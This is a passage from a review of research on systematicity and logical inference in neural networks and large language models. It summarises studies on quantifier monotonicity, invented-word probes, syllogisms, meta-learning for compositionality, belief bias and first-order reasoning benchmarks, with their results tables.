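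Even a fair data set determines the answers for unseen combinations only if the learner assumes that "no" works the same way with every edit. A lookup table that stores the 14 combinations and guesses on the rest fits the training data equally well. The test measures whether a network makes that assumption on its own. Geiger's team built artificial inference data that met their fairness condition, and standard neural models still failed. Networks designed to combine the premise and hypothesis piece by piece did much better, though not perfectly.

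### New combinations in familiar and unfamiliar sentences

Yanaka and colleagues generated their sentences from ten nouns, ten intransitive verbs and ten transitive verbs. Half the pairs are labelled entailment and half non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. To check the labels, they translated every pair into a formula and ran the theorem prover Vampire, whose results matched them all. They tested BERT and two older networks that they trained from scratch: an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and a TreeLSTM, which builds up its representation along the parse tree.

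With only 14 combinations in training, BERT got about 75% of the held-out combinations right, and the other two networks did no better than guessing. When the training data also included every type of edit for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, BERT's accuracy on the remaining quantifiers rose to 100%. The other two networks also improved as the training data grew, but neither reached 100%.

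That looks like systematic behaviour, but it depended on the shape of the sentence. The team made three changes to the test sentences, none of which affects the label:

- an adverb at the start: "Slowly, several small dogs ran"
- a short phrase at the start: "Near the shore, several small dogs ran"
- the edited phrase in object position: "Some tiger touched several small dogs"

Accuracy fell sharply for all three networks, and fell further as the sentences became less like those in training. Even one adverb at the start lowered it. Yanaka and colleagues suspect that the networks predict the label from the beginning of the sentence pair. The quantifier always came first in the training data, so a network could do well by learning what follows from a quantifier in that position, without learning how quantifiers work in general.

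A second experiment put one quantifier inside the scope of another, as in "Several animals that chased several dogs ran". The networks were trained on all the simple sentences and some of the embedded patterns, but not with the quantifiers in the test. BERT scored slightly above chance and the other networks scored at or below chance. Adding more embedded quantifiers to the training data didn't help.

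The team also varied the depth of embedding. "Some dogs ran" has depth 1, "Some animals which chased some dogs ran" has depth 2, and each further clause adds one. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs:

| Training depths | Test depth | BERT | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 75.2% | 75.4% | 86.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 49.9% | 45.8% | 48.4% |
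| 1 to 3 | 4 | 77.9% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 53.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| 3 only | 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 only | 1 | 49.6% | 48.8% | 49.8% |

All three networks were nearly always right at most of the depths they had trained on. One level beyond those depths, they did better than chance, but BERT's accuracy at depth 3 varied by about ten points from run to run, so it had not learned one consistent method. Two levels beyond, their accuracy was close to chance. These deep sentences are very hard, and many human readers would also lose track of one example from the data, which begins "Less than three tigers which accepted several rabbits that loved several foxes".

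In the last row, a network trained only on sentences with two embedded clauses scored 100% on new sentences of that kind but failed on sentences as simple as "Some dogs ran". This failure is harder to excuse than the others. A symbolic system could not fail this way unless it was specially designed to, because it analyses a long sentence by analysing its parts.

Mixing the synthetic data with MultiNLI barely changed BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI, which went from 84.6% to 84.4%, but it reduced the gain on deeper sentences. BERT trained on depths 1 and 2 scored 67.8% at depth 3 with MultiNLI added and 75.2% without it. The extra errors tended to occur when an entailed hypothesis contained a phrase that the premise lacked. Such examples are rare in MultiNLI, and a model that relies on word overlap gets them wrong.

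Xiyan Fu and Anette Frank reached a similar conclusion with newer pretrained models in *SETI* (2023), a set of inference problems that can be solved only by combining simpler inferences. The models solved new problems well if their training had included examples of how to combine the simpler inferences, and did far worse if it had not. A few such examples improved them a great deal, much like BERT's jump from 75% to 100% after two more quantifiers.

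### Familiar function words with invented nouns and verbs

Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, reversed the design by putting new words into familiar structures. An English speaker who doesn't know what a blicket is can still see that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" cannot both be true. The contradiction comes from "all", "some" and "don't", which mean the same thing whichever nouns and verbs they occur with.

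Their artificial language has sentences with a quantifier, a noun and a verb, plus an optional adjective, a modifier such as "that bark", and a negation. The nouns and verbs come in blocks of six nouns and six verbs, ordered from specific to general, like "dogs", "mammals" and "animals". Words from different blocks never occur in the same sentence pair, but all blocks share the same function words. For each pair, the networks had to choose among the seven relations of MacCartney and Manning. Four networks trained on either 20 or 185 blocks, with up to 478,649 sentence pairs from which to learn what "all" and "some" mean. The researchers then tested them on 20 blocks of new words.

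On held-out pairs with familiar words, all four scored between 93% and 96%. The researchers then ran three further tests with new words:

- **Same words in both sentences.** The premise and hypothesis share their noun and verb, as in the blicket example, so the function words alone determine the label.
- **Reversed order.** The researchers took a pair that the network had labelled correctly and swapped the premise and hypothesis. Forward entailment should become reverse entailment, and the other five relations should stay the same.
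- **One changed function word.** They took a correctly labelled pair and changed one function word so that the label changed too, for example from "All blickets wug" to "Some blickets wug".

The networks did worst when the two sentences were exact negations of each other. The table gives accuracy on these negation pairs, with the overall held-out score for comparison:

| Test | Training blocks | BGRU | CONV | SATT | INFS |
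|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar words, all relations | 20 | 95.1% | 95.4% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Same new words, negation | 20 | 55.7% | 73.3% | 23.7% | 90.7% |
| Same new words, negation | 185 | 84.2% | 73.7% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Reversed order, negation | 20 | 63.0% | 63.4% | 66.9% | 57.2% |
| Reversed order, negation | 185 | 70.5% | 77.8% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

BGRU and INFS are recurrent networks, CONV is a convolutional network, and SATT adds attention to a recurrent network. Training on nine times as much data helped in most cases, but no network reached its held-out score. The results also depended heavily on which invented words were in the pair. On reversed negations, accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 to 35 points between blocks that differed only in their nouns and verbs, even with the extra data.

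For the other six relations, the networks labelled at least 90% of reversed pairs correctly after the larger run, so the unsystematic behaviour is concentrated in one relation. The training data may partly explain this. Goodwin and colleagues balanced the nouns and verbs but not the labels, and two sentences in this language can be exact negations only if they share both noun and verb, which few pairs do.

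Geiger's condition also limits what some of the tests can show. The researchers gave each new word a random vector and left it untrained, so a network had no information about whether blickets were a kind of wuggle. If it labelled such a pair correctly, that may have been luck, and an error after one changed word is then weak evidence that it handles "all" or "some" inconsistently. The test with the same words in both sentences provides the strongest evidence in the study, because the function words alone determine the answer.

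All four networks use designs older than the transformer. Each compresses the premise into one vector and the hypothesis into another before comparing them, so it cannot match "blickets" in one sentence with "blickets" in the other, as a model with attention between the sentences can. The study shows that a network can score 95% on an ordinary test set and still behave unsystematically, but it can't show how common this is in later models.

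### Copying a vector from one inference into another

Behavioural tests do not show how a network reaches its answers. Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Potts examined this in 2020 with the data set MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI). In each pair, the hypothesis is the premise with one noun replaced by a more general or more specific one, and in many pairs the noun comes after "not". For example, "The man is not holding a plant" entails "The man is not holding a rose", but the reverse is neutral.

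BERT models trained on general-purpose data failed systematically on the pairs with "not", much as they had on MED. Further training on MoNLI fixed this, even for nouns the researchers had left out of that training.

The researchers then asked whether the repaired model followed the rule. The simplest correct procedure finds the relation between the two nouns, then reverses it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should encode the relation before the reversal.

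To test this, the team ran BERT on two pairs and copied a vector from the first run into the same place in the second. Suppose the first pair has "plant" in the premise and "rose" in the hypothesis, the second has them the other way round, and neither pair contains "not". The second pair is then an entailment. If the copied vector encodes the relation between the nouns, BERT should answer "neutral" for the second pair. If the second pair contains "not", the same copy should change BERT's answer from neutral to entailment.

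BERT's answers changed as predicted on some subsets of MoNLI but not on the whole set, so Geiger's team concluded that the model had only partly learned the procedure. The predicted changes are stronger evidence of this partial learning than a high score, because a network that had memorised surface patterns would not be expected to respond to the copied vector in this way.

### Syllogisms with the shortest or longest chains held out

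Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2026), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, ran a held-out test on larger, pretrained language models. They used an extended version of Aristotle's logic, in which every sentence has one of four forms:

| Symbol | Sentence | True if |
|---|---|---|
| A | All a are b | every a is in b |
| E | No a are b | a and b share no members |
| I | Some a are b | a and b share a member |
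| O | Some a are not b | some a is outside b |

The logic assumes that no group is empty, so "All b are a" entails "Some a are b". "All a are b" and "Some a are not b" contradict each other, as do "No a are b" and "Some a are b". A short list of rules, together with proof by contradiction, is sound and complete for this language. The most important rule derives "All a are c" from "All a are b" and "All b are c". Repeating it produces chains of any length.

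Take these three premises:

- All nurses are hospital staff.
- All surgeons are doctors.
- Some nurses are not doctors.

They entail "Some hospital staff are not surgeons". If all hospital staff were surgeons, then all nurses, being hospital staff, would be surgeons and therefore doctors, which contradicts the third premise. Inserting more links, such as "All surgeons are consultants" and "All consultants are doctors", makes the problem longer without changing its form.

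The researchers generated 30 collections of premises for training and others for testing, each with about 40 premises and 1,333 provable conclusions. They replaced the nouns with invented words ("All preac are verde") so that the models could not rely on world knowledge. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini on two tasks that guide a symbolic prover. In premise selection, the model receives all the premises and a conclusion and must list exactly the premises that the proof needs. In the contradiction task, it must supply a statement that leads to a contradiction once the conclusion is denied. In the example, "Some nurses are not doctors" would be a correct answer.

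The control models trained on chains of every length. For the held-out tests, the researchers removed either the five shortest or the five longest chain lengths of each type of inference from the training data:

| Test | Training data | T5, premises | GPT-4o-mini, premises | T5, contradiction | GPT-4o-mini, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains | all lengths | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
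| Short chains | short ones held out | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Long chains | all lengths | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Long chains | long ones held out | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Holding out the long chains barely lowered accuracy, partly because long chains were difficult even for models trained on them, so there was less accuracy to lose. Holding out the short chains lowered premise-selection accuracy by 15 and 22 points on problems that the control models solved almost perfectly. BERT similarly failed on "Some dogs ran" after training only on longer sentences. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues call the missing ability compositionality, by which they mean taking a long inference apart and using its pieces.

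The size of the drop depends on how strictly one marks the answers. Some answers contained all the necessary premises along with a few unnecessary ones, from which a prover can still build a valid proof. Accepting these would raise GPT-4o-mini's score on held-out short chains by 9 points and T5's by 2, leaving both models about 13 points below their controls. On the shortest chains, GPT-4o-mini would gain 26 points, apparently because a model that has only produced long lists of premises tends to keep producing them.

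The averages also combine very uneven results. On problems like the nurses example, holding out short chains cut GPT-4o-mini's premise selection accuracy from 0.91 to 0.20, and T5's from 0.96 to 0.35. On plain chains of "all" statements, T5 still scored 0.99. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 on the contradiction task for problems like the nurses example, so it could find the key statement there but not list the premises.

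Many wrong answers included premises that were not in the collection. The models often seemed to confuse one type of inference with another that has the same kind of conclusion, and to invent the premise that the other type would need. A prover can reject an invented premise by checking whether it is in the collection.

Neither model is close to the current frontier. FLAN-T5-base dates from 2022 and has about 250 million parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The study reports the best of a few training runs for each model. It shows that the weakness remains after pretraining on ordinary text and about 100 million tokens of specialised training, but it provides little evidence about whether much larger models have the same weakness.

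### Lake and Baroni's claim and the replies

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in *Nature* that the right kind of training can make a standard network systematic. In their method, meta-learning for compositionality, a transformer practises on a large number of miniature languages instead of learning one. Each language has four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them. The network receives some example phrases with their meanings and must work out the meaning of a new phrase. For example:

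- "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue one and "kiki" a green one.
- "dax blicket" means three red discs, and "fep blicket" means three blue ones.
- What does "kiki blicket" mean?

The answer is three green discs. The examples in this language never pair "kiki" with "blicket", so the network must combine them itself. Its weights are fixed at test time, and the words change meaning from one language to the next, so it has to rely on the examples it is given. Lake and Baroni gave people the same kind of task without prior practice and reported that their network matched human performance. They presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. GPT-4, which had no special training on the task, got 58% right.

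Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic, and they found failures at three levels. The first is within a single set of rules. Lake and Baroni's main test used these three:

- "after" swaps the meanings on either side of it.
- "thrice" repeats the disc before it three times.
- "surround" puts copies of the disc on its left around the disc on its right.

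"Red surround yellow after yellow thrice" should mean yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. In the experiment, the colour words were invented too. The network got phrases of this form right 46% of the time, or 70% if a second possible reading also counts. It did well on the nearly identical form "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice". Of 100 phrases generated at random from the same three rules, it got 51 right for every assignment of words to colours, 24 for only some assignments, and 25 for none.

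The second failure is that accuracy depends on the choice of colour word, which should make no difference. In the example above, accuracy was 62% when the newly combined colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

The third concerns new rules. During training, every operation produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a word meaning "repeat five times", but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". Outside that range, it failed even to copy an answer given in its examples. When the researchers retrained it without four-disc rules, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" either, although it had practised with three and five.

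They also object that even perfect accuracy would not by itself answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked for an explanation of systematic behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the new phrases, so the comparison with human ability rests on a strong suspicion that people would do better.

A second group questioned how much recombination the original test required. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that most of the validation languages reused a set of rules from training, with only the words and colours changed. In one language, the network got 41% of answers right. It treated the word for "twice" as "thrice", even though the examples showed otherwise.

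Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, then retrained the transformer and measured this more closely. It reached 95.2% on the standard test. Of the 200 test languages, 178 used a set of three rule types that had occurred together in training, 21 combined familiar rule types in a new way, and one contained a new rule type. Accuracy also depended on length:

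| Words in the phrase | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% |
| 8 (the longest in training) | 64.5% |
| 9 | 16.3% |

A simple length limit could explain the failure at nine words, but not the decline between two and eight, because all of those lengths occurred in training and the network still reproduced at least 99% of the examples it had been given. It also answered both parts of a two-rule chain correctly but failed on the chain itself. When a rule only returned its argument, which no training rule did, the transformer scored 0%.

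The network did usually handle new pairings of familiar rule components, and it could also handle rules that rarely occurred in training. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines pieces it was trained on but does not learn rules in a form that it can apply more widely. Lake and Baroni had themselves said that they expected the method to work only on languages like those in training. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether success within that range is enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. The narrow range is a serious limitation for inference in ordinary language, where new sentences often differ from the training data in several ways at once.

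### Compositional representations in networks that generalise poorly

Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted that a network must represent "Ann" and "introduced" as separate pieces. Recent work has found such pieces inside networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's vectors can be rebuilt from explicit pairs of words and roles, such as "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object.

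Simply adding up the word vectors would not work, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same sum. The researchers use tensor products instead, which multiply each number in a word's vector by each number in its role's vector. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb and using a semicolon to separate the rows, the two sentences come out as:

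- cats as subject, dogs as object: (2 0; 1 0) + (0 1; 0 3) = (2 1; 1 3)
- dogs as subject, cats as object: (1 0; 3 0) + (0 2; 0 1) = (1 2; 3 1)

Plain addition gives (3, 4) for both. The researchers fit word and role vectors of this kind, along with a final linear transformation, to a network's real vectors. They then replace the network's vectors with the rebuilt ones and check whether its answers stay the same.

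They applied this to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included syllogisms. Its accuracy on the syllogisms was 76%, the lowest of the six. When they replaced the model's own vectors for the words of each problem with the rebuilt ones, its accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 points of the original. When they edited one piece, the model gave the expected answer 90.3% of the time across 31 kinds of edit. For example, moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model respond as if the input had described polite economists instead of polite tourists.

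These results are limited because the researchers had to propose the roles for each task themselves, and the sentences came from narrow templates. They also withheld some word-role pairs from their analysis tool, which could usually predict them. But they didn't withhold those pairs from the network, which had been trained on ordinary words in ordinary positions. The test therefore shows that the network stores familiar combinations in a regular way, but not that it could handle unfamiliar ones.

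Other evidence suggests that neural networks often can't recombine what they have learned. McCoy and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks that had met "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest, but have not yet tested, that a network may arrange its vectors neatly only for the combinations that training has shaped. They compare this to a table that stores one vector per word. The vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" may end up in a regular pattern, but if "queen" had never occurred in training, nothing would have put its vector in the right place.

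One experiment has tried to encourage such regularity directly. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) introduces a measure of the error in calculating a phrase's representation from those of its parts. Training transformers to keep this error low for modifiers improved generalisation to new combinations under noisy training conditions (p = 0.023). If the result holds more widely, it would suggest that the regular structure McCoy's team found can help with new combinations, provided that training extends it beyond familiar ones.

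## Logical inference by large language models

Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, which outputs only a label, a large language model can be prompted to reason in writing before it answers. This chain of thought has greatly extended the inferences that neural models can make. The strongest models now solve nearly all short logic problems, even when the premises are absurd, but they still fail on very long proofs. Weaker models also lose accuracy when the text contains irrelevant rules or when the right answer conflicts with what they learned in training.

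### Why written steps help

BERT processes a sentence pair in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential computations whether the inference takes one step or ten. Any intermediate conclusion has to fit into the vectors passed from layer to layer.

A language model runs its whole network again for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and each new token joins the text that it reads next. It can therefore use its own conclusions as premises. Here is a problem in the style of PrOntoQA, with false rules so that general knowledge is no help:

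- Every cat is a reptile.
- Every reptile is feathered.
- Everything feathered is loud.
- Every dog is quiet.
- Tom is a cat.
- True or false: Tom is loud.

The model can write "Tom is a reptile", "Tom is feathered" and "Tom is loud", deriving each sentence from one rule and the sentence before it. A longer problem needs more sentences, while a classifier would need more layers. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) finds that training can teach a model to take more of these steps without writing them, but only up to a point. A drawback of writing the steps is that a mistake in an early sentence becomes a premise for the later ones.

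### PrOntoQA from 2023 to 2025

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tracked the effect of written reasoning over 18 months. They tested nine leading models, three each from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025, on 300 PrOntoQA problems with one to three steps. They chose the hardest settings, which include false and irrelevant rules. The questions are true-or-false, and scores between about 41% and 59% are compatible with guessing under the statistical interval they use.

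The table compares six of the models under two prompts. One prompt contains only the question, and the other adds a worked example of step-by-step reasoning. The token counts are averages per reply.

| Model | Question only | Tokens | With worked example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2023) | 48% | 3 | 74% | 110 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 2 | 94% | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73% | 88 | 92% | 206 |
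| GPT-4o (2024) | 93% | 300 | 93% | 397 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 94% | 1,812 | 92% | 1,790 |
| o3 (2025) | 97% | 891 | 100% | 912 |

The 2023 models usually replied with only "True" or "False", and a worked example greatly improved their scores. Telling them to think step by step was less reliable, and it lowered GPT-4's score from 83% to 75%. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning without being told to, so the example made no difference. McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that most of the progress between 2023 and 2024 came from developers making their models write out their reasoning, through training or hidden prompts. With a worked example, no 2024 model did significantly better than GPT-4. The next improvement came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before replying.

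McGinness and Baumgartner told some models to work backwards from the question, as many theorem provers do. GPT-4 got 98.7% of the problems right, but its written steps followed the requested order in only 45.7% of its correct answers. DeepSeek R1 followed it in 96.7% of its correct answers.

These problems are easy for a prover, and three steps is a short proof, so a score of 100% on them is weak evidence of performance on longer proofs. The long replies also use far more computation than the problems require, since much smaller models did as well when they only translated the problem for a solver.

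### Syllogisms

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 of these, most in Aristotle's four sentence forms, and made three variants of each. One variant uses invented nouns such as "blargs", one reverses the order of the premises, and one does both. The models had to say whether the conclusion follows. Always answering "no" would score 52.5%.

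The models fell into two main groups. Six scored above 95%: Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.6%), GPT-OSS-20B (99.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (99.3%), GLM-4.6 (99.0%), Kimi-K2 (96.0%) and DeepSeek V3.1 (95.8%). Five scored below 70%: Llama 3.3 70B (69.8%), Gemma 3 27B (68.4%) and three smaller Llama models, the smallest of which scored 51.9%. Size does not explain the split, because GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, beat Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion, by about 30 points.

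The best models also handled unusual wording well. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four variants of a syllogism 99% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. Prompting for step-by-step thinking made no measurable difference, but the prompt also required a one-word reply, which leaves no room for written steps unless the model reasons before replying.

Very small models are still weak at logic. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on FOLIO and on P-FOLIO, a related set with longer problems. They call all of these problems syllogisms, although only 17 of the 1,204 in their version of FOLIO have two premises and no "if" or "or". They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and guessing among the three labels would score about 0.33.

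Their best result on P-FOLIO was 0.688, from Flan-T5-large fine-tuned on problems in English. Gemma-2-2b, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.353, and 0.464 when the prompt also named the type of problem, defined it and gave an example. Llama-3.2-3b scored only 0.021 on problems in first-order notation, far below chance, so most of its replies were probably unusable.

None of the several formal notations used to rewrite the problems helped consistently. A compact notation of plus and minus signs raised the fine-tuned Flan-T5-small's score on P-FOLIO from 0.126 to 0.350, but the larger Flan-T5 scored 0.460 with it, against 0.688 with English. These comparisons rest on only 61 test problems.

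### The pull of a believable conclusion

A valid argument can have an absurd conclusion, and an invalid one can have a true conclusion. Poddar and colleagues give these examples:

- Valid but unbelievable: "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk."
- Invalid but believable: "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers."

People tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accept invalid arguments with believable ones, which psychologists call belief bias. The same tendency in language models is called the **content effect**. Poddar et al. measured it by subtracting each model's accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief conflict from its accuracy on those where they agree. The gap was positive for 12 of the 14 models and averaged 10.8 points.

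Some of that gap has nothing to do with belief. Counting conclusions with invented words as unbelievable left the two groups with different shares of invalid syllogisms. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group are. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points unrelated to belief.

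Each model's precision and recall show how readily it accepts arguments in general. From these it is possible to estimate the gap that the model would have if believability made no difference to it:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap | Estimated gap without a content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
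| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking has a large gap but shows little sign of a content effect, since it rejects more than half of all valid arguments regardless of their content. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B are each about ten points above their estimates, which suggests a content effect. The effect is probably larger on ordinary sentences, because half of the syllogisms use invented words, where belief can have no influence. The most accurate models show almost no content effect.

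The team also concludes that the best models struggle to judge plausibility, because their answers match the believability labels only about 52% of the time. The match rate does not support this conclusion, because the prompt asked only about validity, and a model that judged validity perfectly would match those labels 51% of the time.

A shared task at SemEval-2026, a language-processing competition, used a better-balanced set of 960 syllogisms, spread evenly over the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect for Qwen 3 4B, a small model. It also warns that, on a small sample, the official ranking score is sensitive enough to penalise an accurate system for what may be statistical noise.

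### Entailment from memory

A similar bias affects ordinary inference pairs. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li et al., 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice". The sentences in each pair mention the same people or things and differ only in what they state about them.

McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether the hypothesis, without the premise, was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. For example, they changed "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas" and kept the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". A manual check found that the new premise entailed the hypothesis in only 9.6% of cases. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41% of the hypotheses that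 it had labelled true and for 19% of the others. The other two models were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they had labelled the hypothesis true. The researchers call this **attestation bias**, because the statement probably appeared in the model's training text.

Names seem to trigger the memory. Replacing them with other real names of the same kind left the correct labels unchanged, but GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rare names and to 55.3% with common ones. Word frequency also biased the models, which were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. This bias often gives the right answer, because a specific word tends to be rarer than the general word it entails, as "sprint" is rarer than "run".

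These biases can make a model look better than it is. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where attestation predicts the right label and 10.8 on pairs where it predicts the wrong one. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true reduced its rate of false entailments after a random premise only from 41% to 39% for hypotheses it considered true.

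Attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only shortcut that Poliak and colleagues found in fine-tuned classifiers. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the older shortcut comes from the labelled data, while attestation bias comes from pretraining. To reduce attestation bias, the paper has the model produce factual variants of a question and uses the model's answers to them as extra evidence.

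Later work has found related problems. McKenna's team saw a similar drop in a small test of GPT-4. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that models rely on word frequency even more after fine-tuning on inference data. Prior beliefs still influence models that use chain of thought. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with a strong initial belief about a question write shorter reasoning and give fewer grounds for rejecting the other options.

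*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it. For example, learning that a bird is a penguin undermines the conclusion that it can fly. Nearly all the models tested favoured their earlier conclusion. Several correctly labelled the new information as weakening the conclusion but, in the same turn, still answered that the conclusion followed. Repeats of McKenna's random-premise test on the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the original bias remains in them.

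### QMFOL: adding difficulty one dimension at a time

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, built a test in which they could vary each source of difficulty separately. Its predicates take a single argument, such as Fresh(x), so it has no relations like "chases". A program generates each problem in three steps:

1. It makes a chain of rules. At depth 2, these might be "fresh → cheap" and "cheap → popular".
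2. It widens the rules by adding conditions with "and" or alternatives with "or". At width 2, the rules might become "fresh and local → cheap" and "cheap → popular or filling".
3. It merges them into one hidden rule, here "fresh and local → popular or filling", and derives a question from it.

Suppose the problem also states that every food is local and that no food is filling. Then "Every fresh food is popular" is True, and "Some fresh food is not popular" is False. If it instead states that every food is fresh and local, "Every food is popular" is Unknown, because some foods might be filling but not popular.

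The program can also add distractors, rules that share predicates with the others but do not affect the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 then translated the formulas into English and back. The team kept a problem only if the prover Vampire still found the intended label. The final set has 2,880 problems, with depths and widths from 5 to 20 and up to 20 distractors.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage, first overall, then with and without distractors, then by correct label:

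| Model | Overall | No distractors | 20 distractors | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 97.4 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
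| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2 | 87.7 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 76.7 | 50.4 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

The two GPT-5.4 rows give the clearest evidence here that working through the steps first helps. Turning reasoning on raised the score by 37 points. Without it, GPT-5.4 answered "Unknown" to 88% of the problems whose answer was False. Zheng and colleagues explain that models tend to work forwards from the premises. This can lead straight to a true conclusion, but showing that a conclusion is false requires finding a contradiction. Models that do not find one often answer "Unknown".

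Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning stayed accurate even at depth 20 and width 20. Between the easiest and hardest combinations of depth and width, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost 13. DeepSeek's score may be slightly inflated, because the same model also wrote the English.

Distractors hurt Qwen3-32B most, and not because they made the problems longer. Adding about the same amount of meaningless filler to problems without distractors lowered its accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.7%.

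Subject matter affected some models too, although the logical structures were the same across topics. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on problems about universities and 77.9% on problems about mathematics. In one mathematics problem, a premise was that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion was that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2). The premises settled neither this conclusion nor its negation, so the right answer was Unknown. DeepSeek answered True, using the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd. The RTE challenges allowed such background knowledge, but in this test answers must be based only on the premises.

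### Longer proofs

Every rule in a QMFOL problem except the distractors belongs to the proof, so the model does not have to search much. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found clearer limits in eight models with a test based on Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

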